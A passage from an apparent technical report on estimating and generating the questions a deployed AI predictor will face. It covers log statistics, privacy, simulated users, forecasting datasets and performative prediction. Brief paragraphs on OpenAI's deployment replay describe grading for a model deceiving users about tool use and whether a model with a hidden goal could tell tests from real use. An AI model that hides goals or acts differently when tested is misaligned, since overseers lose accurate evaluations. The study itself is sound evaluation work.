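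Anthropic's regular usage reports are more recent, but they contain only statistics, not conversations. In January, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its Claude.ai data captures consumer use and that data from its programming interface mostly captures business use. Its June report (Anthropic, 2026) gives separate results for the two and tracks use by the hour.

Consent could also bias a log against sensitive topics, because people may be more likely to choose a temporary chat or refuse to share their data when they want to ask about an embarrassing symptom. None of these logs closely matches what the clinic's doctors ask, so even a small log of their own questions might be a better guide to λ.

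### Estimating what a log has missed

A log can't show which questions are missing, but it can show roughly how many there are. Suppose the clinic has logged 10,000 queries and sorted them into types, and 2,000 of the queries belong to types that appear only once. The Good-Turing rule estimates the share of coming queries that will be of types not yet in the log:

number of types seen once / number of queries = 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%

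This is because 2,000 of the 10,000 queries in the log have a type that doesn't appear among the other 9,999, so each of those would have been new if it had arrived last. The next query to arrive is in nearly the same position as a query picked at random from the log. If the queries are independent and λ stays the same, the estimate is typically off by less than one percentage point.

If the clinic trains only on logged question types, about a fifth of the questions in use will have no weight in q, so the predictor could answer them badly even if its training error is low.

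The rule can also correct the weight of rare types that are in the log. Suppose 600 types appear exactly twice in the log of 10,000 queries. The estimated share of future queries from types seen once is then 2 × 600 / 10,000, or 12%. Types seen once make up 20% of the log, so sampling in proportion to raw counts gives them too much weight.

The answer depends heavily on how finely the clinic divides the types. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that almost all the tasks in its latest sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample, even though use had spread out, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November to 19% in February. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, that sample covered a million conversations. With broad categories and so many conversations, very little is new. If the clinic counts every combination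 of 20 findings as a type, it will keep seeing new types for years.

The estimate also requires the original counts. If a developer merges duplicates and discards the counts, every type appears once and the estimate is 100%. The estimate is 0% if the developer deletes rare types to protect privacy, because no remaining type appears only once.

### Using a log without exposing the people in it

Clio is designed so that analysts never have to read the conversations. The summarising model leaves out private details, and the system discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model checks the remaining group descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups. The process costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

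A developer could take each topic's share from a system like this and have a program write the questions for each topic. The questions would have roughly the right mix of topics without using anyone's messages, but they would not reproduce the users' wording, omissions or false beliefs, because the summaries remove them.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that no single layer of protection is perfect and that they rely on tests, not a formal guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. With that minimum, a disease that 40 people asked about would not appear in the results.

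Differential privacy formally guarantees that the published result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to written descriptions, but it works well for counts. Suppose each doctor contributes one query and the clinic fixes the list of query types in advance. The clinic then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 to each count, which typically moves it by one or two. Any published set of counts is then at most 2.7 times as likely with a given doctor's query as without it. The noise hardly matters to a count of 700, but it can hide a count of 1 completely, so protecting the people who ask unusual questions makes it harder to learn what those questions are.

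### Replaying old conversations

Developers can also use a log to test a system before release. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replayed conversations for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers used the rate of each kind to forecast its rate after release, then checked the forecasts by grading real conversations in the same way once the model was released.

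OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 cases in 100,000 messages might mean 10 in practice. For 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was by a factor of 21, when it forecast that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 messages and the actual rate was 35.2.

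Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the real one, not from using old conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on older ones. They estimate that with a perfect test system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that the questions people ask one version of a chatbot are a fairly good guide to those they will ask the next, though the researchers caution that this might not hold after a major change in the model's abilities.

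They also tried WildChat, which is older and comes from different users. The average error was then a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. For a developer with no users, a public log may therefore be a rough but useful substitute.

A predictor's developers could use replay in a similar way. For logged questions with known outcomes, they could measure accuracy directly instead of relying on a bound. For the rest, they could check how often the predictor contradicts itself or gives answers very close to 0 or 1.

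Replay might also make it harder for a system with a hidden goal to tell testing from use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which conversations were tests, it flagged 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones, but at least 98.9% of those from each of the standard evaluations.

Rare failures remain hard to find. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting the estimated rates for the extra sampling. They add that this won't be enough if a new model's abilities create dangers that the old conversations don't bring out.

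## What can stand in for real queries before anyone uses the system?

A new predictor has no logs of its own, so its developers have to rely on scenarios, surveys and generated questions instead.

### Turning scenarios into shares

Suppose the clinic plans to offer its predictor to doctors, nurses and patients. The developers list the users, what each is trying to do, what they know at the time, and how someone might misuse the system. They then write a typical question for each entry and estimate how often it will come up.

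| Who asks, and when | Context x | Statement y | Questions per day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, before the test | Jaundice | The patient has hepatitis | 60 | 30% |
| Doctor, after the test | Jaundice, positive test | The patient has hepatitis | 60 | 30% |
| Night nurse, deciding whether to wake the consultant | Fever and confusion since midnight | The patient will need intensive care by morning | 50 | 25% |
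| Patient, at home | The patient claims that a herb cures hepatitis, and takes it | The patient will recover within a month | 28 | 14% |
| Employer, prying into a worker's health | The worker is often tired and absent | The worker has hepatitis | 2 | 1% |

The daily numbers are invented, but a real clinic could base them on its staff rota, calls to its phone line or a short survey. The choice of rows also needs evidence. Kucia and Gawlik drew their topic categories from the students' questions and fixed those categories before sorting the generated questions. If they had drawn the categories from the faculty's web pages, they might have missed topics that students ask about but no page covers.

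A wrong share usually does less harm than a missing row. If nurses turn out to ask half of all questions instead of a quarter, the density ratio for their questions is only 2. If the developers forgot that pharmacists would ask about drug interactions, the ratio for those questions has no limit. A fairly complete list with rough shares is therefore better than a short list with precise ones. (The 1% for prying employers is only a forecast of how often they will ask, and developers may want to train on dangerous questions more than that.)

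Once the European Union's AI Act applies its rules for high-risk systems, Article 10 will require their training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. A developer could use a table like this one to document its assumptions, though the Act doesn't require one.

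### From a table to written questions

The simplest generators start from documents. A program gives a language model a page, asks for questions that the page answers, and keeps the answers as reference answers. The mix of topics in the questions then matches the mix in the documents. If the clinic has forty leaflets on drug side effects and one on jaundice, the generator will produce about forty times as many questions on side effects as on jaundice. The generator in the Warsaw study worked this way.

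Other generators start from seeds, short texts that steer the model. A seed may be a human-written question for the model to imitate or a text that suggests a subject. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used news articles and company forecasts as seeds. They found that without seeds, models tended to propose topics that were too broad or out of touch with current events, and that models tended to repeat themselves even when asked for varied ideas.

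A persona is a description of an imaginary person, such as a nurse in her first month who has never seen a patient with jaundice. The model writes the question this person would ask. Personas add variety, but developers still have to decide how many of them should be nurses.

That decision is explicit in generators that work from a specified mix. Kucia and Gawlik mention DataMorgana, a tool that lets designers set the distribution of questions they expect. With the clinic's table, such a program would pick a row according to its share, fill in a patient's details and have a model write the question. Of 10,000 questions, about 2,500 would come from the night nurse. Kucia and Gawlik point out that these tools still rely on assumptions about future traffic. Any mistakes in the table would carry over into the generated questions.

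### Simulated users

A language model told to act as a nurse may still write like a language model. Naous, Laban and colleagues (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025) tried to solve this by training models on the users' side of real conversations. They used the English part of WildChat and removed near-duplicates. For each conversation, GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in general terms. The models learned to write each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to stop where the user had stopped.

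The larger of their two models, UserLM-8b, imitated people much better than GPT-4o prompted to play a user. Software that detects machine-written text rated real users' first messages 90% likely to be human on average, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's and 3% for GPT-4o's. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. UserLM-8b kept seeking help in 94% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 39% and otherwise tried to answer the question itself. Bigger assistants were not reliably better at playing users. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini on only two of six measures.

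The choice of simulated user also changed how capable an assistant appeared to be. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on a set of programming and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the second score more realistic. They may be right, but UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the information in the task, about 76% compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements of its own, such as a name for the function. No real people worked through the same tasks, so we can't tell which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users.

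A simulated user could give a predictor's developers the vaguely worded, incomplete questions that a scenario table lacks. It doesn't supply the mix of questions, because someone still has to provide the summaries of what users want. Its wording and omissions also come from people who used a free chatbot, and a doctor asking a question between patients may leave out different details.

### A survey before launch

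Asking future users what they would type provides more direct evidence. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CASTLE*, did this at Airbnb, which planned to let travellers search for lodging in ordinary language. Before launch, they showed people a scenario, such as planning a week-long solo work trip to a major city, and asked what they would type into a search box. The scenarios covered five kinds of trip, with three or four variants of each. The researchers discarded answers that were not in English, used Airbnb's own jargon or repeated an exact destination, leaving about 500.

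Five hundred queries are too few to train a search engine, so CASTLE uses them as seeds. A program selects two results from a past search, one that the traveller booked or showed strong interest in and one that got less attention. It gives a language model the details of both places, with a survey answer as a guide to style, and prompts it to write a query that fits the first place better than the second. Each query therefore comes with a reference answer. Three annotators checked 200 examples and agreed with the reference answer 92% of the time on average.

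Wei and colleagues later compared the generated queries with 7,165 real ones. They also tested two older methods, adapted to Airbnb. The InPars-style method generates a query from the description of a single place, and Promptagator does the same with survey answers as examples.

| | Real | Survey | CASTLE | CASTLE with real queries as seeds | InPars-style | Promptagator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
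| Average number of words | 4.4 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| One or two words | 34.9% | 15.6% | 3.9% | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine words or more | 10.0% | 27.6% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Divergence in length | | 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.75 | 9.51 | 9.33 |
| Divergence in features requested | | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The last two rows use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in this report's notation is

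KL = Σ λ × log(λ / q)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over real queries. It is 0 when the two distributions match. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence in the Warsaw study, it has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if users ask something the generator never produces.

Wei and colleagues describe the drop in length divergence from 9.33 to 1.01 as a 9.2-fold improvement, but that figure is probably a poor measure of how much closer the queries are to real ones. A third of real queries have only one or two words, and the older methods produced almost none of these, so their scores depend heavily on the small number that replaces zero in the calculation. CASTLE is clearly better, but its density ratio for these very short queries is still about 9.

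The survey answers were much closer to real queries in length than anything CASTLE generated from them, with a ratio of about 2 for very short queries. The two were about equally close to real queries in the features people requested, such as a pool or a location. CASTLE tends to add detail because its model is given a full description of the place. Where a real user typed "cabin", the system produced "cozy mountain cabin near ski resort". It also rarely produced queries with two aims, such as a romantic place that suits remote work, because the two places in a pair seldom differ in both respects.

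The survey's answers were longer than real searches, and Wei and colleagues think people write more complete sentences in a survey than in a search box. But Kucia and Gawlik suspected that students wrote more briefly in their survey than they would to a chatbot. A survey should therefore imitate the interface as closely as possible.

We don't know whether the closer queries made Airbnb's search better for its users. After training on CASTLE's queries, three of Airbnb's models chose the better of two places much more often. One model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 88.4% and another's from 79.0% to 96.7%. But the test queries came from the same generated set, held back from training. Wei and colleagues report no test on real queries and no comparison with models trained on the older generators' output.

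They also found that accuracy rose from 75.5% with 1,000 training examples to 86.9% with 5,000, then barely changed as the number increased to 50,000. They conclude that the synthetic distribution had begun to limit accuracy. A mismatch with real queries can't explain this plateau, because the test questions came from the same distribution as the training questions. The cause could instead be the model or errors in the reference answers.

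### Forecasting questions from the news

Forecasting is the closest working example of training a general predictor on generated questions. A program generates questions about events, a model answers with probabilities, and the outcomes serve as reference answers.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used this approach to build OpenForesight, a set of 52,183 training questions. They started with 248,321 articles from five news outlets and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write three questions from each article, with short answers taken from the text. One question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Each question comes with background, a date, and a rule for deciding which answers count as correct. They used a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, to check that each question was settled by the article,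 was forward-looking, and had one clear answer.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Discard invalid questions | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove questions that give away the answer | 150,500 |
| Remove unsuitable answer types, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep events settled after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

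A model that has seen the answer before writing a question can easily reveal it in the question. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the exact words of the answer. Rewriting or rejecting questions dealt with about 90% of these, and a text search caught the rest. The researchers also had to keep the outcome out of the news articles they gave the forecasting model as evidence. They used a fixed archive because a search engine may return pages that were updated later, and they left out everything published in the month before the question's date. They trained only on events up to April 2025, when the model they used, Qwen3, was released, and tested on events from May to August.

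Filtering made a large difference. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions that didn't leak the answer improved the model, but training on 10,000 that had passed every filter improved it more.

The scoring had to handle open-ended answers. The model gives one answer and a probability r that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − r)² if the answer is right and −r² if it is wrong. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected score is

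p × [1 − (1 − r)²] − (1 − p) × r² = 2pr − r²

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence, r, equals the chance of being right, p, so the model does best by stating its real confidence. But that maximum is only p², or 0.0025 for an answer with a 5% chance of being right. With so little to gain from difficult questions, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a point for a correct answer. The best r is still p, but the expected score for the same answer rises to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

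They tested the result on 302 questions from five outlets that had not supplied training articles. Training raised a small Llama model's accuracy by 25 percentage points. Their main model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better score for its probabilities than GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion. Its long-term predictions also became more consistent, but on one measure of inconsistency the paper reports a 44% improvement in the main text and 15% in the appendix. By the appendix's figures, the model got worse at making the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

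### What the news leaves out

OpenForesight's question mix reflects which outlets allowed the researchers to copy their articles and which facts make convenient answers, not what users would want to know. Forbes supplied 44% of the articles and the Hindustan Times 32%. People's names make up about 45% of the answers and places 20%.

Filtering narrows the mix further. Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, generated 14,073 questions to test forecasting systems and kept 1,499. Each question they kept had to get the top rating from separate checks on its quality, its clarity and whether a program could later find the answer. When a person checked 100 of them, three had no valid answer, and they estimate a rate of about 4%, compared with 8% on Metaculus, a leading site for human forecasters. *FutureSim* (2026) applies Chandak and colleagues' method to more than 10,000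 articles and keeps 330 questions. Such strict filtering is useful in a test, but in training it removes the ambiguous and slow-to-settle questions that people also ask.

Writing questions from reports of what happened creates another bias. The question about Ukraine's prime minister presupposes that parliament will confirm someone. If every such question comes from an article about a completed vote, the model never trains on votes that parliament postponed, and it may learn to predict that scheduled events will nearly always take place.

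Developers can avoid this by writing questions before the outcome is known. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used past events but gave the question-writing program only articles published before a cutoff date. Another model, with access to later news, then determined what had happened. Bosse and colleagues generated questions about events that had not yet happened, and the answer to 71% of them turned out to be "no".

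*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) comes closest to including expected demand. The researchers gathered about 800 web sources and told a language model to write questions that a reader of each source "would naturally ask". These questions were written before the events happened and used in one stage of training. However, the model had to imagine what readers would ask, and the researchers combined its questions with others from the prediction market Polymarket, so their effect is hard to separate.

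### Do generated questions help with ones that people wrote?

The evidence here is encouraging. Turtel and colleagues, at the company Lightning Rod Labs, trained a model on 5,120 generated yes-or-no questions. They tested it on 500 new generated questions and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

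| Test questions | Before training | After training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 0.243 | 0.198 | 19% |
| Written by people | 0.247 | 0.179 | 27% |

The model improved more on the questions that people wrote, so it learned more than patterns specific to the generated questions. It had a lot of room to improve, since its original scores were barely better than answering 0.5 every time. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Metaculus questions may also be easier to learn about because the news covers their subjects more widely. They did not train a second model on questions written by people, so the result doesn't show whether that would have worked better.

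Chandak and colleagues did make such a comparison. They trained the same model separately on three sets of 20,000 questions:

- yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people write the questions
- questions with short answers, generated from Forbes articles
- half of each

On new generated questions, the Forbes set raised the average score from −0.009 to 0.086, the mixture to 0.065, and the Manifold set only to 0.004. On questions from Metaculus, the Manifold set and the mixture both helped, but the Forbes set did not. So each kind of training question helped most on similar test questions, and the mixture gave the best balance.

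This is weaker support for matching q to λ than it looks, because the sets differed in format as well as in who wrote them. Turtel and colleagues generated yes-or-no questions, like those on Metaculus, and training on them transferred well. This suggests that the format may have mattered more than the author, though the two teams used different models and methods. Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 Metaculus questions to their final training set. On 449 later Metaculus questions, the resulting model beat several larger ones, including DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS-120B did much better.

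A third comparison is less clear. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, collected 1,568 Polymarket events with dated news. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model on 1,028 of these events and compared it with one trained using Chandak and colleagues' method. They scored both models with a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers.

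| Model | Later Polymarket events | FutureX, a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Chandak and colleagues' method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet | 0.626 | 0.528 |

The generated questions did not help on Polymarket events, but we can't conclude that the questions were the cause. AlphaBet also learns to search for evidence, while the other method trains a model to interpret preselected articles. After that training, the model used its search and analysis tools less than before, 8.3 times per forecast instead of 12.4, and the researchers think this probably explains its poor result. AlphaBet improved by about 14% on both tests despite training only on Polymarket events, which suggests that much of what it learned was general forecasting skill.

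Even the questions people wrote for these sites are an imperfect substitute for λ. *FutureSim* notes that prediction markets cover relatively few events and concentrate on sports, cryptocurrency, entertainment and US politics. People write these questions for others to forecast or bet on, so they don't include what a nurse would ask about one patient when deciding whether to wake the consultant.

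### Questions from the Scientist AI's own explanations

The Scientist AI would generate many of its questions while trying to explain its data. In the 2026 design, the Explainer is a trained model that proposes statements relevant to a query. Bengio and colleagues compare these statements to the steps in a language model's written reasoning, except that each statement has its own probability. If the query is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, and the predictor would estimate how likely the sketch is to be correct.

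The same thing can happen with the doctor's question about a patient with jaundice. Suppose the Explainer proposes the statement "the test is positive". The predictor now has three more questions to answer: how probable a positive test is given jaundice, and how probable hepatitis is with each result. At the clinic, the answers are 0.34, 0.90 and 0.05, and combining them by the law of total probability gives

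0.34 × 0.90 + 0.66 × 0.05 = 0.34

The first and last numbers are both 0.34 by coincidence. Bengio and colleagues expect this slower method to produce more accurate and consistent answers than the network's immediate ones, which can be unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

In use, the process starts with a user's query, so the extra questions stay close to what the user wants to know, but in training it starts with the records in the dataset. If the dataset contains a thousand articles about a new cancer drug and two about fatigue, far more of the questions will be about the drug, even if the clinic's patients complain of fatigue every day. A perfect Explainer would still produce this mix, because its purpose is to find what accounts for the data.

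Causal models, which the 2025 proposal would sample from its world model, can also supply interventional questions, which are about what would happen if someone changed something. In a model where hepatitis causes jaundice, seeing that a patient has yellow skin raises the probability of hepatitis from 0.02 to 0.34, but dyeing the skin yellow leaves it at 0.02. A program can generate the question about dye, with its answer, by removing the arrows into skin colour, setting the colour to yellow and simulating everything else. Doctors need answers of this kind whenever they choose a treatment, but a program that picks variables at random would be as likely to generate a question about dyeing skin as one about giving a drug.

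This design allows developers to add questions based on a scenario table, but Bengio and colleagues require that the effects of the system's deployed answers never influence its training. A table that the developers finalize before training meets this condition. Logs collected after release are harder to use, because the system's earlier answers may have influenced what people asked next.

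## How does deployment change which questions are asked?

Even if a developer matches the training questions to λ exactly, λ may have changed a few months after release. Seasons and news change what people ask, and so does the system itself, because users react to its answers.

### Changing the event or changing the question

A prediction can change the event it is about, which changes the right answer to a question without changing the question. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. LawZero gives an example of deliberate influence, in which a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup forecasts a loss and then throws the game.

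A system can also change what people ask. If it answers well about jaundice and badly about fatigue, doctors will probably bring it more questions about jaundice and fewer about fatigue. This changes λ, but the probability of hepatitis given jaundice is still 0.34. A change in λ caused by the system's own use is called a deployment-induced shift.

One answer can change both the mix of questions the predictor is asked and the right answer to a question. Suppose the predictor tells the night nurse that a patient will probably need intensive care by morning. The nurse wakes the consultant, whose treatment lowers the risk. If the consultant complains about the call, the nurse may also stop asking the predictor. Developers need to distinguish the two effects because weighting the training questions can correct for a new mix but not for a changed right answer.

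Perdomo and colleagues' theory covers both effects because it lets the model influence every part of a case. In their simulations, loan applicants change what they put on their forms to get a better score. Similarly, a patient might start mentioning a fever after learning that doing so leads to a faster appointment.

### Retraining on the questions a model attracts

The usual response to a shift is to retrain on recent data, but the new model then changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if this process has come to rest, so that retraining on the data its own deployment produces gives the same model back. Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A stable model θ* then satisfies

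θ* = the θ with the lowest average loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ*)

The very limited network described earlier shows how retraining can reach such a point. It has to give the same answer for jaundice with a positive test (posterior 0.90) and jaundice with a negative test (0.05). If a share s of the training questions are about positive tests, its best answer is 0.05 + 0.85 × s. Suppose high answers discourage doctors whose patients tested negative from asking, so that next month's share of questions about positive tests is 0.2 + 0.6 × this month's answer. A developer who starts with a share of 90% and retrains monthly gets answers of 0.82, 0.64, 0.54 and 0.50 in the first four months. The answers approach 0.45, where retraining changes nothing.

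Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three quantities are:

- ε, the sensitivity, which limits how far the distribution of cases moves when the model's parameters change by one unit
- γ, which measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum
- β, which limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the case changes

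Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how sharply the loss rises away from the best model. Each retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. In the example, γ and β are both 2 because the loss is a squared difference, and ε is 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.51, so the distance roughly halves each month.

If the doctors react more strongly to the predictor's answers, retraining may never converge. Suppose that each month they ask only the kind of question that the last version got most wrong, to see whether the update fixed it. When the predictor answers 0.90, they ask only about negative tests, so retraining lowers the answer to 0.05. They then ask only about positive tests, and retraining raises it back to 0.90. The answer alternates between these two values forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example.

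The theorem is hard to apply to a real predictor because it requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters (γ > 0), and a neural network's loss usually isn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the distribution depend on a network's answers instead of its parameters. This fits a question-answering system better, because users see only the answers.

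Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. But people remember how a system has performed, so a doctor who gave up on it after a bad month may not return when it improves.

If deployment changes only which questions are asked, a predictor that matches the posterior on every question is always stable. A predictor that is wrong only on questions people have stopped asking is also stable. Its error in use is zero, and retraining on its logs never exposes its mistakes because the logs don't include those questions.

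A stable model also doesn't necessarily have the lowest average loss on the data it produces. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the gap between a stable model and the one with the lowest loss can be arbitrarily large. But the lowest average loss is a doubtful goal for a question mix. In the first example, the stable answer of 0.45 has an average squared error of 0.180, while an answer of 0 has 0.164. The answer of 0 has a lower error only because it discourages doctors whose patients tested positive from asking, which cuts their share of the questions from 47% to 20%. Those who still ask get an answer of 0 when the posterior is 0.90.

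### When users with bad answers leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study what happens when people stop using a system that serves them badly. For each group of users, their model is

users next round = users this round × share who stay + new users

The share who stay falls as the group's error rises. After each round, the developer retrains on data from whoever is left.

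Even fixed rates of leaving can change the mix of questions quickly. Suppose questions about an unusual liver disease start at 10% of use, and each week 80% of the people who ask them stay, compared with 95% of everyone else. If nobody new arrives, after ten weeks questions about the disease fall to about 1.1% of the original total (10% × 0.8¹⁰), while all other questions fall from 90% to about 54% (90% × 0.95¹⁰). Questions about the disease then make up about 2% of the remaining questions.

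New users slow the decline but don't prevent it. Suppose the clinic starts with 100 people who ask about the disease and 900 who don't, and each week 5 new people join the first group and 45 join the second. The second group stays at 900 because 45 people also leave it each week. The first group shrinks towards 25, the size at which 5 people leave each week and 5 arrive. People who ask about the disease are then 10% of new users but only 2.7% of all users. A developer who samples the log in proportion to use would conclude that hardly anyone wants to ask about it.

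A shrinking group declines faster when retraining makes its answers worse. In the limited network example, suppose equal numbers of doctors arrive each week with questions about positive tests and questions about negative tests. The share of each group that leaves in a week is proportional to the squared error of the answer it gets. The developer starts with a slightly uneven mix and retrains whenever the numbers of doctors have settled.

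| Retraining | Share of questions about positive tests | Network's answer | Average squared error | Squared error for negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The average error on the training questions falls by more than four fifths, so the developer sees steady improvement, but the answers for patients with a negative test get three times worse. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, ε is about 2 near an even split, which is above the limit of 1, so a small imbalance grows.

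Hashimoto and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that must give one number to two groups, one of which needs −1 and the other 1. An answer of 0 treats them equally, but any small difference in the groups' sizes grows. In a simulation, they start with two groups of 1,000 users and a classifier that is about equally accurate for both, and add 1,000 new users to each group every round. Random differences in accuracy gradually make the groups unequal, and after 500 rounds one group supplies almost none of the data.

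These examples depend on the network having limited capacity, so that improving its accuracy on one group lowers its accuracy on the other. The effect is therefore most likely where a predictor already performs poorly.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on a real task. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, varying the proportions. They then paid people online to retype tweets in one of the dialects with a system's help, and asked how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. From 1,000 responses, the researchers estimated how satisfaction and retention depend on the training mix and simulated what would happen over time. With ordinary training, about 0.7 of the people typing the minority dialect would stay, and giving more weight to high-loss examples raised this to 0.85. This shows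 that the training mix affects whether people say they would stay, but it doesn't show the full loop, because the departures and later rounds were simulated.

People may also leave for reasons other than errors. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) notes that users of a medical diagnosis system may stay if it classifies them correctly, but loan applicants may stay if they are approved. A predictor could have users of both kinds. The patient who believes a herb cures hepatitis might leave a predictor that correctly gives a 31% chance of recovery for a chatbot that gives 90%. If such patients leave, the log will contain fewer questions with false premises, even though patients are as likely as ever to hold false beliefs.

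### When trust brings harder questions

Good answers can lead users to ask harder questions. A doctor may begin with questions she could answer herself, find that the system gets them right, and then ask about cases that puzzle her.

Suppose the average squared error is 0.001 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. If 5% of questions are hard at first, the overall average is 0.0035. If users come to trust the system and the share of hard questions rises to 30%, the average becomes 0.0157, more than four times as high, although the network hasn't changed. A developer watching only the average might think the system had got worse. The average can also improve because the system serves some users so badly that they leave. To tell what is happening, developers have to track the error on each kind of question separately.

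Retraining on recent logs helps more here because it gives hard questions more weight as they become more common. But users ask them before the retraining happens, when they have just learned to trust the answers.

The possibility also affects Assumption 4.13 in the Scientist AI paper. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on deployed questions. The distribution of those questions, λ, may depend on the dataset but not on how far training has progressed. If better versions of the predictor attract harder questions, λ changes during training. Suppose 1% of deployed questions have answers off by more than 0.1. If the share of those questions grows tenfold, 10% of answers will be off by that much, even though the predictor hasn't changed.

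### Measured changes in what people ask

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about individual users. The researchers asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The data covers about 138,000 conversations between December 2022 and January 2026. Over time, participants used ChatGPT for a wider range of topics. The paper reports increases of 33% for health and 19% for mental health between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Participants also revealed more kinds of personal information, and did so more often. This would make a predictor's contexts x longer and more specific.

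ChatGPT proposed some of the questions. It suggested a direction in about 43% of exchanges, and participants followed the suggestion in 18%. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a clear increase after the release of GPT-4o. Longer conversations may explain part of the rise, since they offer more chances to follow a suggestion. A developer who builds training questions from such a log is partly training the new system on questions that the old one suggested.

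Karnam and colleagues can't show why the topics changed, because over the same period the model improved, the product gained features, and people had more time to learn what it could do. Their sample also leaves out the people who matter most in Hashimoto and colleagues' model. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT, got bad answers and left.

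Karnam and colleagues calculate that nearly 95% of the 2.6 million users in the public WildChat log had only one conversation, and just 837 met their study's requirements. The log doesn't show whether the users with one conversation were dissatisfied, had only one question, or returned under a different internet address.

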